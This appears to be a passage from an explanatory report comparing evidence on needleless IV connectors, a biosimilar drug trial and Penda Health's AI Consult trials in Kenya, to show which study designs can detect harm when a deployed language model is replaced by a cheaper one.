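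That explanation doesn't fit the whole pattern very well. In the study by Jarvis and colleagues, infections rose in every unit and ward that switched to the new valves, and the rate fell to about where it had started after the return to the old connectors. Any other cause would have to have appeared and disappeared with the valves. At the long-term hospital, the rate stayed high despite several training sessions on how to use the valve, which counts against the possibility that infections fell because staff took more care once they knew about the problem.

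Cassandra Salgado led the 2007 study and was one of Jarvis's co-authors, so the two studies may share some patients. The Nebraska study provides more independent support.

A hospital can find the cause of a problem and still be slow to remove it. *Investigation of a Bacteremia Outbreak in Dialysis Patients* (De Souza, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialysis department in Brazil that began using a new brand of valved connector on 30 January 2024. Routine monitoring found more bloodstream infections in February, and the investigators learned about the new brand by asking staff what had changed. They recommended pausing its use, but the hospital had many of the connectors in stock and kept using them through March, when infections rose further.

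The department stopped using the connectors for good on 10 April. It recorded six infections in the first ten days of April and two in the next fifteen. If the risk had stayed constant, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the fall by itself is only modest evidence that the connectors raised the risk. The delay in stopping is the more useful lesson for the health assistant's developer, who may also have paid in advance for a replacement that turns out to be harmful.

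### A reassuring comparison of 3,074 hospitals

The findings led to official warnings. *An in vitro comparison of standard cleaning to a continuous passive disinfection* recounts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that split-septum connectors might be preferable to some mechanical valves. In 2010 the FDA ordered every manufacturer of positive-displacement valves to monitor their safety in use. These valves push a little fluid towards the patient when a nurse disconnects the tubing.

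*Innovative Use of Existing Public and Private Data Sources for Postmarketing Surveillance* (Tabak, Johannes and colleagues, 2016) compared infection rates at 3,074 American hospitals. The study combined public infection figures with a manufacturer's customer records to identify 758 hospitals that used the manufacturer's newer positive-displacement connector, MaxPlus. Those hospitals had 1.03 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, compared with 1.13 at the others. After adjustment for the type of ward and hospital, the ratio was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.02. Because the interval includes 1, the study didn't establish that the newer connector was safer, but the result met a non-inferiority margin of 1.23.

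Four of the five authors worked for CareFusion, which made the connector. The fifth, Jarvis, consulted for CareFusion and several other medical companies but was not paid for this study. Tabak and colleagues argue that public infection data avoid the conflict of interest that arises when manufacturers collect their own. The infection counts do avoid it, but CareFusion employees supplied the customer records and did much of the analysis. According to Infection Control Today's *CareFusion completes post-market surveillance positive displacement needleless connectors*, CareFusion announced that the FDA considered the company's monitoring duty fulfilled.

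The result doesn't contradict the earlier studies. Tabak and colleagues did not know which connectors the other hospitals used, and many of those connectors may also have had mechanical valves. They also compared hospitals that had chosen different products, and did not follow any hospital through a switch. A hospital that pays for a newer connector may also be more careful about infection control in general.

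Some of the 758 hospitals probably used other brands as well. Mixing brands makes the two groups look more alike, which makes non-inferiority easier to show. Tabak and colleagues considered this unfavourable to their product, but that would be true only if they were trying to show that the connector was better. Suppose a connector caused 1.4 times as many infections and a hospital used it for half of its patients. The hospital's overall ratio would be 1.2, which is below the margin. Mixing probably doesn't explain the MaxPlus result, since the estimate was below 1 and hospitals that ordered the product every month had a similar ratio of 0.95. But the same method could wrongly clear a worse product. An overseer comparing companies that use different language models would have the same problem if some companies sent only part of their traffic to the cheaper model.

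### A trial of a cheaper drug

Unlike the connectors, the drug tested in Norway's NOR-SWITCH trial was introduced to save money. It was a *biosimilar*, a close but not identical copy of a drug made in living cells. The trial, published in 2017, enrolled 482 adults whose illness was stable on infliximab, an expensive treatment for some kinds of arthritis, bowel disease and psoriasis. The researchers randomly chose half to switch to the biosimilar, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had switched.

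After a year, the disease had worsened in 26% of patients on the original drug and 30% of those on the biosimilar. At the unfavorable end of the 95% confidence interval, the biosimilar was 12.7 percentage points worse. That was within the 15-point margin, so the biosimilar passed.

Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence about the average patient than a before-after comparison, but the trial gives very little information about rare harm. If none of the roughly 240 patients on the biosimilar had a particular severe reaction, the rule of three would still put the upper limit on its rate at about 1.2%. If the original drug caused such a reaction in 1 patient in 1,000 and the biosimilar doubled that rate, a group of this size would have a 62% chance of recording none. The trial's margin was also wide enough to allow worsening to rise from 26% to almost 41%. An increase of that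 size may be tolerable for a flare-up that doctors can treat, but it would be far too large for missed heart attacks.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model in live care twice. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes that clinicians type during a visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician makes every decision.

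*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a quality-improvement study of nearly 40,000 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, which made the study stronger than a before-after comparison. Doctors reviewed 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were authors.

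The evidence on patients' health was much weaker. When staff telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to quality of care. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), apparently because they felt they got what they came for.

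Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the group with the tool and five in the other. Each group had one death. Reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused any of the harm, although in three cases the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, especially since the reports depend on staff noticing problems.

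*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous test, which ran from April to July 2025. It was a *cluster-randomized trial*, which assigns whole groups of patients at random. Each group was the patients of one of 103 clinicians. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

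The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The unadjusted rates slightly favoured the clinicians without the tool, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference. It accounted for considerable differences between clinics and clinicians. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that depends on it so heavily would be a weak basis for a narrow safety margin.

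Death or hospitalization occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but these results better support the warning in their discussion that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equivalent safety. They add that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

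The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment or referral when they arrived. This was sensible, because researchers should not delay emergency care to ask for consent. But the trial therefore provides little evidence about the patients for whom a missed warning would matter most.

### Replacing the model inside the tool

Both Kenyan studies compared having the tool with not having it, so neither tested what would happen if Penda kept the tool and replaced its model with a cheaper one. Korom and colleagues note that the tool's design makes it easy to substitute another model, including a cheaper one. The model did change between the studies. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that the first study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Agweyu and colleagues report using a release from May 2025. Their trial began enrolling patients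 in April, so the model may also have changed partway through. Comparing the two studies' results would not show the effect of changing the model, because the studies measured different outcomes in different patients.

A direct comparison would give one group of clinicians the evaluated model and another the replacement. Showing that deaths and hospitalizations were less than 1.25 times as common with the replacement would take about 130,000 patients per group. This assumes the rate of these outcomes in the trial's group without the tool and the trial's planned allowance for similarities among each clinician's patients.

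Switching to a cheaper model would not save enough to pay for such a trial. The evaluated model cost about four cents per patient, and Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a model at one twenty-fifth of the price would save about $15,000 a year. A small clinic network may be wiser to keep the evaluated model than to test whether a cheaper one is safe. A company with hundreds of millions of users could save far more, so it has much less excuse for not paying for a good test.

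Even a trial that large could miss harm caused by the model, because most people who go to hospital would have gone whatever the model advised. Suppose bad advice from the model causes 5% of deaths and hospitalizations. If the replacement doubled the number caused by bad advice, the total would rise by only 5%. A limit of 1.25 on the total would allow that number to become six times as large. The developer should therefore count the outcomes and also have clinicians judge whether the model's advice contributed to each one.

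Penda could look for safety problems in a cheaper model by running it on notes it already has from the first study and checking whether it raises the same alerts as the original. During that study, Penda ran the tool in the background for the clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. In three of that group's five safety reports, acting on those alerts might have prevented the mistake. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who later died.

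A cheaper model that is slightly less accurate but much faster might prevent more errors in practice. Penda picked GPT-4o partly for its speed, and early in the study many clinicians got its advice too late because the system had slowed down. Tests on prepared cases would not show the benefit of speed unless they included the time clinicians have to act.

### What each study design can establish

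The developer of the health assistant can randomly assign users to the old or new model, as in a staged release. A hospital that rents a model often can't, because the supplier may replace it for everyone on the same day. The hospital then has to choose among weaker study designs.

| Design | What it can establish | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before-after | Harm changed at about the time of the switch | Existing trends, seasons and anything else that changed |
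| Interrupted time series | Harm changed by more than the earlier trend predicts | Another change in the same month |
| Switch-back | Harm rose with the new component and fell when it was removed | Regression to the mean, and greater care after the alarm |
| Cluster crossover | Harm differed between the components when the same groups used both | Effects that last from one period into the next |

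An *interrupted time series* uses many measurements on each side of the switch to separate its effect from a trend that was already under way. A common version fits the equation

log(harm rate) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *S* + *d* × *S* × (*t* − *T*),

where *t* is the month, *T* is the month of the switch, and *S* is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards. The number *b* describes the earlier trend, *c* the sudden jump at the switch, and *d* any change in the trend after it.

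The trend can be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose a hospital's infections are already falling by 2% a month, and a new connector then makes them 50% more common than they would have been. A comparison of the 24 months before the switch with the 24 months after would show an 8% fall, and the hospital would wrongly credit the connector with an improvement. A month-by-month time series would show infections jumping at the switch.

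This matters for later connector studies. In the data that Tabak and colleagues used, hospitals reported only about 55% as many infections as an earlier national baseline predicted. *Comparison of central line-associated bloodstream infection rates*, which covered 140 months, found fewer infections after hospitals moved to another type of connector. Some of that fall might reflect the general trend rather than the new connector, depending on how the analysis handled the trend. The increases that Jarvis and colleagues found are harder to explain by the trend if infections were generally falling at the time.

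In a *cluster crossover*, groups such as hospital wards use both components, one after the other, in random order. Half of the wards might use the evaluated model in March and the replacement in April, while the rest do the reverse. A flu outbreak in April then affects both models equally, and each ward is compared with itself. This is usually the strongest of the four designs if there are enough wards and the old model is still available.

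When a hospital uses one model and then another, the two periods can be hard to compare because clinicians may learn from the first model. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. If the clinicians who saw alerts had then moved to a cheaper model that missed more problems, their own improvement would have hidden some of its failures. A gap of a week or two between the periods would not solve this, because clinicians would still remember what they had learned.

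A supplier could make the hospital's job easier by switching customers on different dates, because hospitals still using the old model would provide a comparison for those that had already switched.

### Where connectors and language models differ

Connector infections were common enough for hospitals to count. Detecting the increase from 6.15 to 9.49 infections per 1,000 catheter-days with 80% power would take about 8,700 catheter-days in each period, by a simple calculation. Sixteen units with ten catheters each would reach that total in about eight weeks. Detecting the same proportional increase in a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would take about 5.4 million conversations with each model.

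Hospitals also had a routine way to find the harm, because patients with a fever were already admitted and a laboratory could test their blood for bacteria. The health assistant's developer has no such routine and may never hear from people harmed by bad advice.

Evaluators of AI models also have less time than the long-term hospital, which had 24 months of records on each side of its switch. An interrupted time series must cover each model for long enough to estimate a trend. If every model lasts only two or three months, as the free ChatGPT defaults did in 2026, the effects of successive replacements will be hard to separate.

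The Kenyan evidence is also limited because a trained clinician stood between the model and the patient. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians could ignore such advice, but they also ignored good advice. They fully followed the alerts in only about a fifth of cases, and the experts considered their decision to follow or disregard the advice justified in only 28%. A cheaper model might do little additional harm in that setting because clinicians often disregard its advice, but it could do much more harm in an app whose users have no medical training.

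Language models are much easier to compare than connectors in one way, because two models can answer the same message. A developer can therefore find many of a replacement's mistakes before anyone acts on them. Hospitals can't try two connectors on the same catheter to see which one would cause an infection, and they learned that the valves were dangerous only after patients had become ill.
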